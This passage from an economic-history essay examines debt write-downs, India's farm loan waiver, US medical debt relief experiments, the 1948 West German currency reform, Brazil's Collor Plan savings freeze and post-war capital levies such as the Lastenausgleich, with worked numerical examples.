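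Countries with larger write-offs did not grow faster than countries with smaller ones. Overhang alone would predict that larger cuts help more, at least up to the point where the debtor has a reason to invest again. Reinhart and Trebesch suggest that what matters is ending the crisis for good. The 35 modern crises took 97 separate agreements to resolve, and the average default lasted more than seven years. Poland signed seven deals before its final one in 1994. A government that expects to renegotiate in two years is in much the same position as the American companies waiting for the Supreme Court.

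The value of a write-off also depends on how much relief the debtor has already received through postponement. France's war debt in 1934 was 52 per cent of GDP at face value but only 25 per cent at present value (what the promised payments were worth at the time), because the Americans and British had already given it considerable relief on paper by stretching repayment over decades at low interest. *Official Debt Restructuring Through the Paris Club* (2018) draws the same distinction for debts that poorer countries owed to the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that negotiate together. It concludes that creditors granting relief face a trade-off between helping growth and restoring sound public finances.

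### India's farmers and American patients

The evidence is much less encouraging for households. In February 2008, a year before a general election, India's government announced that it would write off overdue farm loans for about 40 million farmers, at a cost of some 600 billion rupees. Farmers with up to two hectares had the overdue sum cancelled in full, and larger farmers got a quarter off if they paid the rest. Only loans already overdue at the end of 2007 counted, so nobody could qualify by stopping payment after the announcement, but farmers who had managed to repay on time got nothing.

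*The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout* (Giné and Kanz, 2018) compared districts where the waiver covered a large share of lending with districts where it covered little. It found no effect on farm productivity, wages or consumption. Repayment worsened faster in the districts with more relief, and riskier lending by the banks did not explain the difference. Defaults also began to follow the electoral calendar more closely, which suggests that borrowers were withholding payment in the hope of another waiver. Banks shifted new lending towards districts where they had written off less.

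Overhang theory predicts that farmers freed from debt will invest more. *What Does Debt Relief Do for Development?* (Kanz 2016) tested this by comparing households on either side of the eligibility rules, and found that those who got relief invested less and became less productive. They expected banks to refuse them new loans and turned to informal lenders instead. The waiver made new loans harder to get, which may matter more than the cancelled debt to a farmer who buys seed on credit every year.

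*Borrowers' Distress and Debt Relief* (Mukherjee, Subramanian and Tantri, 2018) finds that the waiver's effect depended on whether bad weather had put farmers in real difficulty. Among those it had, farmers who got the waiver repaid later loans better than similar farmers who did not. The waiver made repayment worse among farmers who had not been in such difficulty. Relief therefore did roughly what its supporters hoped for people who could not have paid and what its critics feared for people who could, a difference hidden by an average over both groups.

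The best-designed test of household debt relief comes from the United States. In two experiments between 2018 and 2020, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (*The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, 2024) worked with RIP Medical Debt, a charity that bought and cancelled unpaid medical bills, to choose at random whose bills it would cancel. This removes the main doubt about the other studies, because only chance determined who got relief. The experiments cancelled $169 million of debt for 83,401 people, about $2,000 each.

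On average, medical debt relief did not improve people's access to credit or their mental health, or reduce their financial distress. Credit access did improve modestly for people whose debts would otherwise have appeared on their credit reports, and mental health got worse in some groups. People who got relief also became somewhat less likely to pay their other medical bills.

The results are disappointing, but the debts were unusual. The charity could buy them for pennies on the dollar because hardly anyone expected to collect them. Most of the patients had probably stopped paying long before, so the bills took very little of their earnings and cancelling them hardly changed their monthly budgets. The workshop owner, by contrast, gives up on repairs because the bank will take the 90. The experiments are much weaker evidence about debts that lenders actively collect, such as a mortgage or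 a loan secured on a farmer's land.

### Moral hazard

Lenders usually object that debt relief creates moral hazard. The strongest support comes from India, where defaults rose in the places that had received the most relief and varied with elections. The evidence from American patients points the same way but is weaker. Indian banks also moved their lending elsewhere, much as credit became scarce for Japan's vassals after the decree of 1297.

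The evidence from whole countries is more mixed. Some economic theories predict that a government which defaults will lose its reputation and suffer for it over many years. Reinhart and Trebesch found that the credit ratings of middle-income countries had risen by 21 per cent on average two years after their final debt deal and by 40 per cent after five. But some governments in their sample, including Argentina and Ecuador, borrowed heavily again after cutting their debts and soon defaulted again. Ratings did not recover after the war-debt defaults of the 1930s, though they may not have meant much, since Moody's had kept rating Britain and France highly after they stopped paying.

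Borrowers seem to change their behaviour most when they expect relief to come again and think their own conduct will affect who gets it. An Indian farmer had good reason to think both, because elections recurred and overdue loans qualified for relief. An American company in 1935 had much less reason, because the cancellation had followed a rare change in the value of money and covered companies that had paid on time as well as those that hadn't. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues make a similar case about the London debt agreement. Other indebted countries could not expect Germany's treatment because none mattered as much to Europe's recovery, and lenders who had taken losses had reason to examine the next borrower more carefully.

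The cost of a write-down therefore depends partly on what borrowers conclude from it, and governments cannot easily control that in advance. Governments usually say that a waiver is the last one, but farmers may not believe them, which is another form of the credibility problem.

### Paying according to capacity

The negotiators in London considered moral hazard from the start. After the First World War, the Allies had asked Germany to pay what it could afford and left a commission to work out how much that was. Any sign of prosperity could raise the bill. German leaders knew that if they raised more money for reparations, the Allies would probably ask for more, and some historians think they let the currency collapse in 1922 and 1923 partly to show that they could not pay. This was debt overhang for a whole country, and the debtor also controlled much of the evidence about its own wealth.

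In 1952 the German negotiators asked for a firm escape clause that would let Germany reduce or stop payments if its trade balance got into serious trouble. The Allies refused, fearing that a future government would discourage exports to trigger it. Germany got only the right to ask for consultations, and the treaty barred all courts from hearing disputes over that article. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues describe the agreement as linking repayment to exports and capping the share of export earnings that could go to creditors. Guinnane describes fixed yearly sums that the negotiators set with Germany's likely surplus in mind. His account fits better with the refusal of the escape clause and with later events, since the payments stayed the same when the surplus multiplied.

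The London terms are therefore a weaker precedent for a claim on future gains than they first appear. The size of the debt depended on capacity to pay, but the creditors got no share of the boom that followed. A claim on gains would have worked more like part-ownership. In the workshop example, the bank could have swapped its 100 for 60 plus half of any value above that. The owner would still have made the repairs, since she would have spent 10 and kept 15, and the bank would have got 75, the same as it did by cutting the debt. If the bank had asked for more than two-thirds of the gain, she would have left the machines broken. The arrangement also works only if the bank can see what the workshop is really worth, and the reparations of the 1920s failed on this point.

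One part of the agreement did depend on a future event, the reunification of Germany. West Germany did not think it should pay all the debts of the whole country, so the creditors agreed to postpone some of the back interest until reunification. Holders of the old bonds got certificates that would then be exchanged for new bonds. The negotiators assumed that a reunified Germany would be richer and could afford more. They also judged, reasonably, that no German government would turn down reunification to avoid paying a few old bondholders. A promise tied to tax receipts would have been less safe, because a government can let tax receipts fall.

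The conference chose certificates over ordinary bonds because it did not want a market price that newspapers could quote as the odds of reunification. Investors traded the certificates in Frankfurt anyway until the 1970s, usually at about 8 per cent of their nominal value. Two days after reunification in 1990, Germany announced that it would issue the new bonds, although it could have argued that reunification was incomplete without the pre-war provinces beyond the Polish border. By then it had bought back many of the certificates, and the remaining bonds had a face value of 240 million marks, a trivial sum beside the cost of rebuilding the east. The promise held for 37 years, but because it cost Germany so little to keep, it is weak evidence of whether a government would honour a claim to a large part of its gains.

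## Converting money and freezing accounts

A currency reform changes almost every claim stated in money on the same day, including banknotes, while a debt write-down changes what particular borrowers owe. Gurley counted 24 such reforms in Europe between October 1944 and May 1952 in *Excess Liquidity and European Monetary Reforms* (1953), a figure Tribe cites. Gurley writes that Europeans generally agreed at the time that hyperinflation was an imminent danger unless governments drastically cut the amount of money and other liquid assets people held.

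### Too much money at fixed prices

European governments had paid for the war largely by printing money and borrowing, and had fixed prices to keep the extra money from raising them. People could buy little beyond their rations, so their unspent wages piled up in bank accounts. This created a monetary overhang, meaning that people held more money than they would have chosen to if they could spend it freely.

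The Nazi government froze prices in 1936 and wages in 1938. Dornbusch and Wolf reproduce figures showing that German national income was 3.73 times the stock of money in 1937 and 0.18 times in 1948. If people had wanted to hold the same amount of money relative to income as in 1937, about one Reichsmark in twenty would have been enough. That overstates the excess, because output was abnormally low in 1948 and official figures missed much of the black market. Tribe thinks economists have exaggerated the problem, but does not deny that the surplus money held back recovery.

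Workers earned an average of 0.95 Reichsmarks an hour in 1947–48, while a cigarette cost 7 on the black market and a kilogram of butter 900, more than four months' wages. Many workers stayed away from their jobs to barter, and employers paid in goods to get them back. Barter was harder for factories than for households, because a factory needs many particular materials and has to find suppliers who want what it makes. Recorded industrial output stalled in mid-1947 at about half its pre-war level.

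A government in this position could let prices rise until the money was no longer excessive. Italy did so, and its price level doubled between 1945 and 1949. In France, where the government made only half-hearted attempts to block money, prices rose fivefold. Dornbusch and Wolf explain why prices keep rising in practice, although one jump is enough in theory. Inflation reduces the value of taxes before the state collects them, the government prints money to fill the gap, and workers and lenders start demanding more frequent adjustments.

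A government could also block accounts, freezing part of everyone's money and later releasing it or turning it into a forced loan to the state. This lets officials release the money if output recovers faster than they expected. But savers still think of frozen money as theirs and spend more freely from the rest, so the government has to freeze more than it would have to cancel.

Conversion at a loss exchanges old money for a smaller sum in new money, which permanently cancels the surplus. Of Gurley's 24 reforms, twelve only froze money, eight only converted it and four did both, as West Germany did. Japan, which froze deposits in 1946, combined freezing and conversion with inflation. Dornbusch and Wolf note that most democracies preferred freezing, and that almost none of the countries that converted had an elected government at the time.

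### The West German reform, step by step

In the autumn of 1947 Lucius Clay, the American military governor, heard rumours that the Soviet authorities were about to print new banknotes in Leipzig. He had Deutsche Marks printed secretly in Washington and shipped to Germany late that year without telling the Economic Council, the body of German representatives in the American and British zones. German experts joined the work only in April 1948, when they were kept in isolation at an American barracks near Kassel. They drafted the laws in detail, but the Allies, chiefly the Americans, had already settled the terms.

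The military governments announced the reform on Friday 18 June. From Monday shops traded only in Deutsche Marks, and people had until midnight on Saturday 26 June to declare and hand in all their old money. The first law did not include the conversion rate for deposits. The governments published that rate during the week, and it took effect on 27 June, the day after the deadline.

Everyone could exchange up to 60 Reichsmarks in notes for 60 Deutsche Marks, roughly a week's pay for a working man, 40 of them at once and 20 later. Many accounts describe this as a gift of equal starting money, but Tribe's reading of the laws shows otherwise. Someone with fewer than 60 Reichsmarks in cash got less, and he thinks this happened to many poor urban households. Someone with a bank account paid for the allowance twice, because the bank took another 540 Reichsmarks per person from the balance. The main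 rates were these:

| Claim | What 100 Reichsmarks became |
|---|---|
| Wages, rents and prices | 100 Deutsche Marks |
| Bank deposits | 10, then 6.50 after October |
| Mortgages and other private debts | 10 |
| The German state's own debt | Nothing |

Banks had used their customers' wartime savings to buy government debt, so savers had lent to Hitler's war effort, mostly without knowing it. By 1948 that debt was worthless, so the banks could not have repaid their depositors in full even without the reform. The reform made this loss official and determined who would bear it. To keep the banks solvent, the military governments gave them new claims on the regional states.

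The authorities put half of each converted deposit into a free account and half into a blocked one, and promised rules for the blocked half within ninety days. Prices rose over the summer, and in October the authorities cancelled 70 per cent of the blocked money, released 20 per cent and moved 10 per cent into investment accounts. Households seem not to have expected the cancellation and had already spent much of their free money.

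Suppose a family of four rents a flat and has 10,000 Reichsmarks, including 240 in notes. The allowance gives them 240 Deutsche Marks and uses up 2,400 of their Reichsmarks. The other 7,600 Reichsmarks become 760 Deutsche Marks, half of them blocked. In October they lose 266 of the 380 blocked marks, which leaves them with 734 Deutsche Marks in total.

Their neighbours, also a family of four, own a house worth 20,000 with a mortgage of 10,000, and have just enough notes to claim the allowance. Before the reform the two families were about equally rich. The reform cuts the mortgage to 1,000. If the house keeps its price, the neighbours are now worth 19,240 Deutsche Marks, 26 times as much as the savers. The wages they use to pay the mortgage have not changed. The later levy on owners of real assets was meant to narrow this gap in wealth.

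Borrowers who guessed that the reform was coming could do better still. Someone with 10,000 Reichsmarks in the bank and a debt of 10,000 could repay it in full beforehand. If he waited, he would have about 650 Deutsche Marks left and owe 1,000. Dornbusch and Wolf report that people did use idle Reichsmarks to pay down debts, and that towards the end the old currency was of little use except for this and buying rations.

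### What it did for shops and output

On the black market, butter cost 195 times its official price on 19 June and 4.3 times on 30 June. Absence from work fell from an average of 14.7 per cent of the workforce over the previous six months to 6.3 per cent in July. Industrial production rose from 51 per cent of its 1936 level in June to 79 per cent by the end of the year and 89 per cent the following April.

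Dornbusch and Wolf call monetary reform, tax cuts and the freeing of prices the primary vehicles of the recovery, and they give American aid the smaller role of sustaining it. They acknowledge that the production figures probably overstate the reform's effect. Firms had been making goods to store or barter, and these did not appear in the statistics until there was money worth selling them for. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser used energy consumption to argue that output had kept growing throughout 1947, though other historians dispute his reading. Grünbacher also attributes the full shops to hoarded stock.

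The rate of ten to one is harder to defend than the reform as a whole. American planners chose it in 1946 by comparing money and output with their 1938 levels. Tribe cites a contemporary estimate that the money stock had fallen from 300 billion Reichsmarks at the end of the war to 173 billion by early 1947, because money had been left behind in lost territory or frozen in the Soviet zone. On those figures, a rate of about six to one would have left as much new money in circulation as ten to one would have at the end of the war. British officials had wanted a much milder rate, at one point 2.5 to one with some deposits blocked, but the Americans dismissed the idea.

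Dornbusch and Wolf, by contrast, think ten to one was too generous, since the cost of living rose by about a tenth between July and December 1948. But people who had gone without for years would have rushed to the shops whatever the rate, so the price rise doesn't prove that the rate was too generous. Edward Tenenbaum, the American officer who worked with the German experts, argued that a bold reform at the wrong rate was better than a timid one at the right rate. Tribe similarly thinks that by 1948 some reform was needed to revive the money economy, and that its exact terms may not have mattered much.

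Evidence from other countries gives little support to the idea that harsher cuts brought faster growth. Italy, Austria and West Germany all grew quickly, though Italy had no monetary reform. Britain also had none and did poorly, and some countries that reformed their currency grew slowly too.

### Belgium and the exchanges that failed

Belgium acted within weeks of its liberation. In October 1944 the finance minister, Camille Gutt, announced on the radio that people had to deposit all notes above 100 francs. One reason for haste was a suspicion that the retreating Germans had duplicate printing plates and could flood the country with money. Each person could swap 2,000 francs for new notes. The government also blocked bank deposits but exempted balances from before the German invasion of 10 May 1940, so the freeze applied to money made under the occupation.

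A trader with 100,000 francs in wartime notes got 2,000 at once and could withdraw 3,000 in November. Of the remaining 95,000, the state froze 38,000 until production recovered, and converted the other 57,000 into long-term government bonds to be paid off from special taxes. He lost nothing on paper, while a German saver lost more than nine-tenths of his savings.

The operation cut the money supply from 160.7 billion francs to 96.4 billion. The German offensive in the Ardennes that December set it back by bringing in large numbers of Allied troops who were paid in francs. The government had hoped to hold prices at 160 per cent of their 1938 level, but by June 1945 they had reached 343 per cent. That rise cost the trader a good part of what he had seemed to keep. Food imports eventually broke the black market, and Belgium bought them with the foreign currency the Allies paid it for supplying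 their armies.

Dornbusch and Wolf use cases like this to distinguish the stock of money from the flow of new money. A reform removes the existing surplus, but the surplus returns if the government keeps printing to cover its deficit. Hungary exchanged its notes at four to one in December 1945 without closing its deficit. Prices soared again, and the hyperinflation ended only with the next exchange, in August 1946, at 400 octillion to one (a four followed by 29 zeros). Austria's first reform, in July 1945, failed for the same reason as Hungary's first exchange.

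Finland's currency reform failed because it covered only 8 per cent of the money supply. The government had people cut every banknote above 100 marks in two, so that one piece remained money at half the face value and the other became a bond the holder could not sell. The reform did not touch bank deposits.

### The Collor Plan

Brazil tried the same approach in peacetime 45 years later. Prices rose by 56 per cent in January 1990, 73 per cent in February and 84 per cent in March, according to Bresser Pereira and Nakano's *Hyperinflation and Stabilization in Brazil*. Fernando Collor de Mello, the first president Brazilians had elected directly in almost thirty years, took office on 15 March and announced the freeze the next day.

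The idea of freezing accounts came from economists trying to explain why the price freezes of the 1980s had collapsed. Brazilians kept their savings in accounts whose balances rose with inflation and could be spent almost at once. Whenever inflation suddenly dropped, people moved that money into goods and prices rose rapidly again. By the 1989 election, the main candidates' camps had taken up the proposal to freeze these savings first.

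Under the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 8024* (1990), bank customers could convert up to 50,000 cruzados novos into the new currency, the cruzeiro. The state would repay the rest, with interest and adjusted for inflation, in twelve equal monthly instalments from 16 September 1991. Someone with 170,000 got 50,000 immediately and, a year and a half later, began receiving 10,000 a month before adjustment. The freeze took about three-quarters of the money in the economy out of circulation overnight, according to the dissertation *The impact of the Collor Plan on daily life*. It describes a break in social relations and everyday economic habits as well as in finance.

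Ninety days later Bresser Pereira and Nakano judged that the plan had failed. Inflation had returned and a recession had begun, which earlier plans had avoided. The government launched a second Collor Plan in 1991, but inflation came under control only with the Real Plan of 1994. In *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 165*, Justice Cristiano Zanin of the Supreme Court credits the Real Plan with adding the concern for sound public finances that the earlier plans lacked. Freezing accounts does not reduce the deficit, which was also the problem in Hungary.

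Savers objected to the freeze itself and, separately, to the interest they lost on money that stayed in savings accounts. Several plans between 1987 and 1991 changed the inflation index that banks used to credit those accounts. If prices rose by 40 per cent in a month and the new index recorded 20, an account of 1,000 grew to 1,200 when it should have grown to 1,400. Most of the compensation since then has been for this lost interest.

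The banks' confederation went to the Supreme Court in 2009 to have the plans declared constitutional, and the courts later suspended many of the savers' lawsuits to await the ruling. In 2017 the banks and savers' groups agreed a settlement in which savers would drop their suits in return for set payments, and the Court approved it in March 2018. It originally left out the first Collor Plan because, as Cleber Toledo's *Acordo para compensar perdas na poupança não abrange confisco do Plano Collor* reported, a lower court had held that the state had properly adjusted the frozen sums for inflation. An amendment of May 2020 extended the settlement to people with lawsuits over that plan, according to a filing by the AGU, the federal government's legal office.

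Idec, a consumer body that signed the deal, reports in *Planos econômicos* that 240,869 savers had joined by 2022 and that the banks had paid out 3.6 billion reais, including lawyers' fees. Temóteo (2026), in *Planos econômicos*, put the total at almost 6 billion reais by June 2026.

In May 2025 the Court ruled that the plans had been constitutional, though Zanin acknowledged that they had harmed savers and that the harm deserved correction. The Court gave people 24 months to join the settlement. Its bulletin, the STF's *Informativo 1182*, records that under the second Collor Plan savers whose money was never frozen can now claim only by joining the settlement, although judgments already final still stand.

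On 12 November 2026 the Court closed the case and left the deadline for joining the settlement at 3 June 2027 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Supreme Court Closes Savers' Case*, 2026). According to the savers' federation's figures, cited in Borges's *STF encerra ação sobre planos econômicos sem analisar pagamento a poupadores* (2026), more than 250,000 people have yet to join, they are owed about 5.7 billion reais, and roughly 30 per cent of the original savers have died. The federation had asked the Court to make payment automatic, but the judges did not consider the request. Savers are completing about 5,500 settlements a month, and at that pace fewer than 40,000 more will have joined by the deadline. The rest may go on suing, but they may well lose now that the Court has held the plans constitutional.

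### Secrecy and speed

A conversion takes money only from people who still hold it on the day it happens. In the last week before the German reform, when everyone could tell it was close, the black-market price of a cigarette went from 5 Reichsmarks to 50 and the dollar traded for up to 1,000. If the date and rate had been published in advance, anyone with goods to sell would have refused money earlier, and the savers least able to find goods would have been left holding it. Converting quickly also depended on preparation. Denmark's central bank could exchange the currency in July 1945 because it had been secretly printing new notes since 1943, under German occupation. In France the finance minister rejected a full reform partly because he thought it technically impossible when communications were so badly damaged.

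People in Germany knew that a currency reform was coming, although its date was kept secret. Germans and others had drafted more than 250 proposals by June 1948, and the long wait encouraged hoarding, which worsened the shortages that the reform then relieved. Belgium avoided most of this by acting quickly.

Secrecy also kept the people who would bear the loss out of the decision. No German parliament debated the rate of ten to one, and the British voiced their doubts about it only within the Allied negotiations. The new currency's exchange rate is a rough measure of how this affected trust. On the free market 100 Deutsche Marks bought 35 Swiss francs in July 1948 and only 19.5 in December, after prices had risen and the authorities had cancelled most of the blocked money. By April 1949, with prices steady, they bought 60.5. The central bank wrote in its report for 1948 and 1949 that savings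 were growing remarkably. It had an interest in thinking so, but the rise in the exchange rate fits its account.

Dornbusch and Wolf conclude from such cases that confidence depends on whether a government can meet its commitments afterwards, so a government that cancels a debt it cannot pay may look more reliable than one that still pretends it will pay. Brazil fits this conclusion. The Collor government promised to repay the frozen money, and the courts found that it had adjusted the sums properly, yet Brazilians still call the freeze a confiscation. West German savers lost their money for good but were soon saving again, probably because prices stabilised in Germany and not in Brazil, although the Allied occupiers also never had to face the savers at an election.

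Collor had imposed the freeze by provisional measure, a presidential decree that takes effect at once and Congress votes on afterwards. In 2001 Congress passed Constitutional Amendment 32, which forbids using such measures to seize savings or other financial assets. An ordinary law could still authorize a seizure in principle, but the bill would have to pass through Congress in public, giving savers time to empty their accounts.

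## Levying wealth once and collecting it over years

A capital levy reaches houses, farms and factories as well as money. Because it taxes what people owned on a past date, legislators can debate it in public for years, which planners of a currency reform could not risk. West German politicians argued about the Lastenausgleich for four years after its reference date.

### How a levy is put together

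Economists like a one-off levy because nothing people do afterwards changes what they owe, so if they believe it will not be repeated, they have no reason to save less or move away. O'Donovan points out that governments can therefore charge a much higher rate than under an annual wealth tax, and that they have to value everything only once. The drawback is that the owner carries the risk of later changes in value. Someone whose factory was worth 100 on the reference date and 40 five years later still owes the charge on 100, while someone whose factory triples in value owes nothing extra.

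Several governments set the reference date to match a currency reform, since people had to declare their cash then anyway. France chose 4 June 1945, the first day people exchanged old banknotes for new ones, and announced the levy more than two months later.

Valuing everything else is the hard part. West German officials used the standard values that tax offices had set for land and buildings in 1935. France had no annual wealth tax, so it had no such values. Because buyers had speculated in land during the war, the French tax office valued farmland at 1937 and 1938 prices, adjusted for the rise in food prices. It valued furniture at 120 per cent of its insured value. Owners of unlisted shares made their own estimates, and most gave the face value. Brassac reports that in April 1947 the office gave up on these estimates and imposed a formula.

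Exemptions keep a wealth levy manageable to administer. French officials had expected 3.5 million returns if they taxed single people with more than 100,000 francs. They doubled the threshold to 200,000 francs, well above the average adult's wealth of about 120,000 francs, and expected 2 million returns.

Governments then have to decide how quickly people must pay. If every owner had to find a tenth or a half of her wealth in cash within a month, many would have to sell assets at once and prices would collapse. Instalments avoid this, and if they are spread over enough years, owners can pay out of income without selling anything. But the levy's real yield then depends on inflation over those years. Payment in kind, in which owners hand over shares or government bonds instead of cash, avoids both problems, but the state then has to manage the assets it receives.

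O'Donovan's list of post-war European levies, adapted from Robson's 1959 survey, shows how differently governments combined these choices:

| Country | Reference date | Rate on wealth | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 January 1948 | 1.5% a year | 8–22 years |
| Belgium | 9 October 1944 | 5% | 7 years |
| Denmark | 1946–47 tax year | Up to 10% | 1 year |
| Finland | 1945 tax year | 2.4–21% | 5 years |
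| France | 4 June 1945 | 3–20% | 4 years, later halved |
| West Germany | 21 June 1948 | 50% | 30 years |
| Italy | 28 March 1947 | 6–60% | 7 years |
| Netherlands | 1 January 1947 | 4–20% | 2 years |

The rate alone is a poor measure of how heavy a levy was. A charge of 50 per cent over thirty years can be easier to bear than one of 20 per cent over two, especially if officials value the property at old prices.

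### The Lastenausgleich and an estate of 100,000 marks

The West German law of 1952 imposed three charges. The main one was on the net wealth of households and companies. The other two took back part of what people and businesses had gained when the currency reform cut their debts.

*DIE LINKE Capital Levy* (Bach 2020), a study for the parliamentary group of Germany's Left party, describes how officials calculated the main charge. They added up a household's assets and subtracted its debts. Owners could also deduct war damage from the value of their buildings. Financial assets such as deposits and shares were exempt up to 150,000 marks, a generous limit meant to reflect what savers had already lost in 1948. Households with up to 25,000 marks could then deduct 5,000. Above that, the deduction fell by 100 marks for every extra 200 of wealth, so it disappeared at 35,000. The levy was half of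 what remained.

A household with 10,000 marks in taxable property owed 2,500, or a quarter. One with 30,000 owed 13,750, and anyone with more than 35,000 owed half. For comparison, the average annual wage in 1952 was 3,852 marks.

A landlord who owned rental housing with a 1935 value of 100,000 marks, no debts and no bomb damage would have received no deduction and owed 50,000 marks. A Finnish citizen who owned rental housing in West Germany argued in court that the state was taking half his property without compensation. The Federal Fiscal Court rejected the argument in 1963, in a judgment reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe. The levy cost him 2.2 per cent of his taxed wealth a year, and the judges observed that owners could usually pay it out of income and that the market value of his buildings was far above their 1935 value.

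On those terms, the landlord with 100,000 marks paid 550 marks a quarter, or 2,200 a year. In another case published by Haufe, a farm owner paid at a similar rate, 1,067.20 marks a quarter on taxable wealth of 203,100 marks.

In 1952 the landlord's yearly payment of 2,200 marks was more than half an average wage, so the levy hurt. But over thirty years he would pay 66,000 marks on a debt of 50,000, equivalent to only about 2 per cent interest. *Data Appendix for Wealth and its distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) gives higher rates of 4 per cent on farms, 5 on other real estate and 6 on business assets. The rates in the law may have worked differently from ordinary interest. If the landlord could earn 5 per cent on his money, the thirty payments cost him as much as a single payment of about 33,800 marks at the start. If his buildings would really have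 sold for 200,000, the levy of "half" took about 17 per cent of what he owned.

The payments were fixed in marks, while Brassac's figures imply that West German national income in current marks roughly quadrupled between 1953 and 1970. If the landlord cleared 6,000 marks from his rents in 1953, the levy took 37 per cent of that. If his income then kept pace with the country's, the levy took about 9 per cent by 1970. Inflation accounted for part of this fall. Even at 3 per cent a year, the 2,200 marks he paid in 1979 would have bought only what 990 had bought in 1952.

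When an owner emigrated, all remaining instalments fell due at their cash value. Owners who stayed could settle early at a discount that was substantial at first, and those who were old, unemployed or on welfare could apply for reductions. Married couples got only one allowance until the Constitutional Court struck down that rule in 1961.

Companies also owed about 8.1 billion marks under the main charge, compared with 6.9 billion for households, according to the 1953 tax statistics. Officials counted a household's shares at only half their value to avoid taxing the same wealth twice in full.

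### What the German levy raised

Brassac and Bach both put the total at about 60 per cent of a year's output or income in 1952, which is probably too high. Bach's total is 42 billion marks, which would make a year's output 70 billion. But Albers and colleagues put the main charge at 17.8 billion marks, or 16 per cent of 1952 national income, which implies an income of about 111 billion. On that basis, 42 billion would be closer to 40 per cent.

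The gap between 40 and 16 per cent has a different cause. Bach added up all the marks people paid over nearly three decades, including interest, whereas Albers and colleagues converted the main charge to its value at the start. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a mark due in thirty years is worth 23 pfennigs today. With the other levies included, Albers and colleagues put the loss at 21 per cent of national income, or a tenth of private wealth. That seems the fairest measure of what owners gave up in 1952, though 40 per cent is closer to what the state eventually collected.

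Receipts fell slowly in marks and quickly as a share of the economy:

| Period | Average yearly receipts | Share of national income (Brassac) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–59 | 2.1 billion marks | 2.2% |
| 1960–69 | 1.7 billion marks | 0.9% |
| 1970–79 | 1.2 billion marks | 0.3% |

The percentages are calculated from the same low base and are probably more than a third too high. For the mid-1950s, O'Donovan gives about 1.3 per cent of output, while Brassac gives 2 to 3 per cent of national income. The pattern is the same in both. By the 1970s, the levy was a minor nuisance for most people still paying it.

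### Turning the levy into compensation

Bach notes that West Germany's public finances were in surplus, so legislators did not need the money to balance the budget and could build the law around compensation. The committee that drafted the final version explained in its report in the Bundestag papers that it put the charges before the benefits because the state could distribute only what it had first collected.

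The draft in the Bundestag's *Bericht des Ausschusses für den Lastenausgleich* (1952) put the receipts into a separate fund that could pay only for compensation, not for the cost of running the scheme. The federal government was liable only up to what the fund held, but it could borrow up to five billion marks so that claimants did not have to wait for the levy instalments. The draft also allowed a claimant to take over property directly from someone who owed the levy.

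Claimants could get eight kinds of help. The main compensation was for lost property, such as a farm in Silesia or a bombed workshop. The others were pensions, payments for lost household goods, loans to start a business, housing aid, a hardship fund, compensation for savings that expellees had left behind, and other support programmes. According to the preamble, accepting help did not mean giving up a claim to property in the east.

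In practice, the state helped people according to need long before it compensated them according to loss. It had paid out about five billion marks by 1953, but compensation for specific property did not start until 1957, and officials were still processing claims in the early twenty-first century. A factory owner who had fled from Breslau might have received a pension and a flat within a few years but waited a decade or more for any compensation for the factory. O'Donovan thinks the law's levelling aim took priority over its promise to restore old fortunes, at least when it mattered most.

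The levies on property covered only about two-fifths of the total. The federal and regional governments put in about 61 billion marks up to 2001, and from the early 1970s their subsidies exceeded the levy receipts. Judged by its own aim, the Lastenausgleich worked well as a way to start paying millions of people quickly. But it transferred less from people the war had spared to those it had ruined than its name suggests, because ordinary taxpayers, including many of the war-damaged, bore much of the cost.

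The post-war levies reduced inequality a little. Albers and colleagues estimate that they cut the share of wealth owned by the richest 1 per cent by three percentage points, counting the whole levy debt as a loss in the early 1950s and comparing the result with a West Germany without the levies. Their later article, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (2026), reports that the top share fell from close to 50 per cent in 1895 to 26 per cent in recent years. Three points is about an eighth of that fall, which is a lot for one set of taxes. But the estimate also suggests that even a levy with a headline rate of 50 per cent leaves most large fortunes in place when people have thirty years to pay.

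### France and the problem of war profits

The French levy of 1945 had two parts because it had two stated aims, to bring in revenue and to tax everything people had gained during the war. One part, a levy on wealth, started at 3 per cent above 200,000 francs and reached 20 per cent above 300 million, a rate officials expected 71 people to pay. A single person with 10 million francs, more than eighty times the average, owed 594,000, or about 6 per cent, before any deductions for children.

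The tax on war gains looked far more severe, with rates from 5 per cent up to 100 per cent on gains above five million francs. The tax office calculated a gain by separating "old" wealth, held before 1940, from "new". For example, a trader might have had three million francs in June 1945 and been able to show that he had owned one million of it before the war. From the remaining two million, he could deduct half the income he had declared during the occupation, since he had presumably saved some of it honestly, and a flat 50,000 for cash he might have had in 1940. If he had declared 600,000, his taxable gain was 1.65 million and he owed 445,000 francs.

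But if he could convince the office that he had owned another million all along, perhaps as gold in the cellar, his bill fell to 97,500. The office had little evidence to contradict him. Increases in the price of old assets were exempt too, so a family that had owned a building since 1930 paid nothing on its wartime rise in value. A special deduction for farmers turned out to help rich Parisians who owned land in the country.

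People declared 293 billion francs of gains and owed about 9 per cent of that in tax. The tax on gains had brought in 20.5 billion francs by 1951, compared with 76 billion from the wealth levy. Contemporaries thought that profiteers had paid mainly through the wealth levy, as other rich people did, and Brassac agrees that many escaped the tax on gains. Nobody has worked out how much tax they escaped. The separate attempt to confiscate illegal profits did no better. By 1950 the state had recovered only about a quarter of the 147 billion francs in penalties it had imposed.

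Brassac nevertheless calls the levy as a whole "fairly successful", against the usual view. The 2.4 million returns covered about 85 per cent of private wealth, which is impressive for a country that had just been liberated and had never taxed the wealth of the living. The returns also helped officials collect income and inheritance taxes. There were no large sales of property, because people could pay largely out of income. In a sample of about 2,300 Parisian returns, the typical bill among the top 0.01 per cent of French earners was about 7 per cent of what they owned and 60 per cent of a year's income, spread over several payments.

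Brassac's other argument, that the levy raised roughly the 130 billion francs officials had hoped for, is weaker because officials made their forecast in francs, which then lost value to inflation. Bills came to 12 per cent of national income but payments to only about 3.2 per cent, and inflation caused much of the drop. Even a taxpayer who met all four deadlines paid only about half the original bill in real terms. According to figures O'Donovan cites, the levy's share of tax revenue fell from 13.6 per cent in 1946 to 0.7 per cent by 1949.

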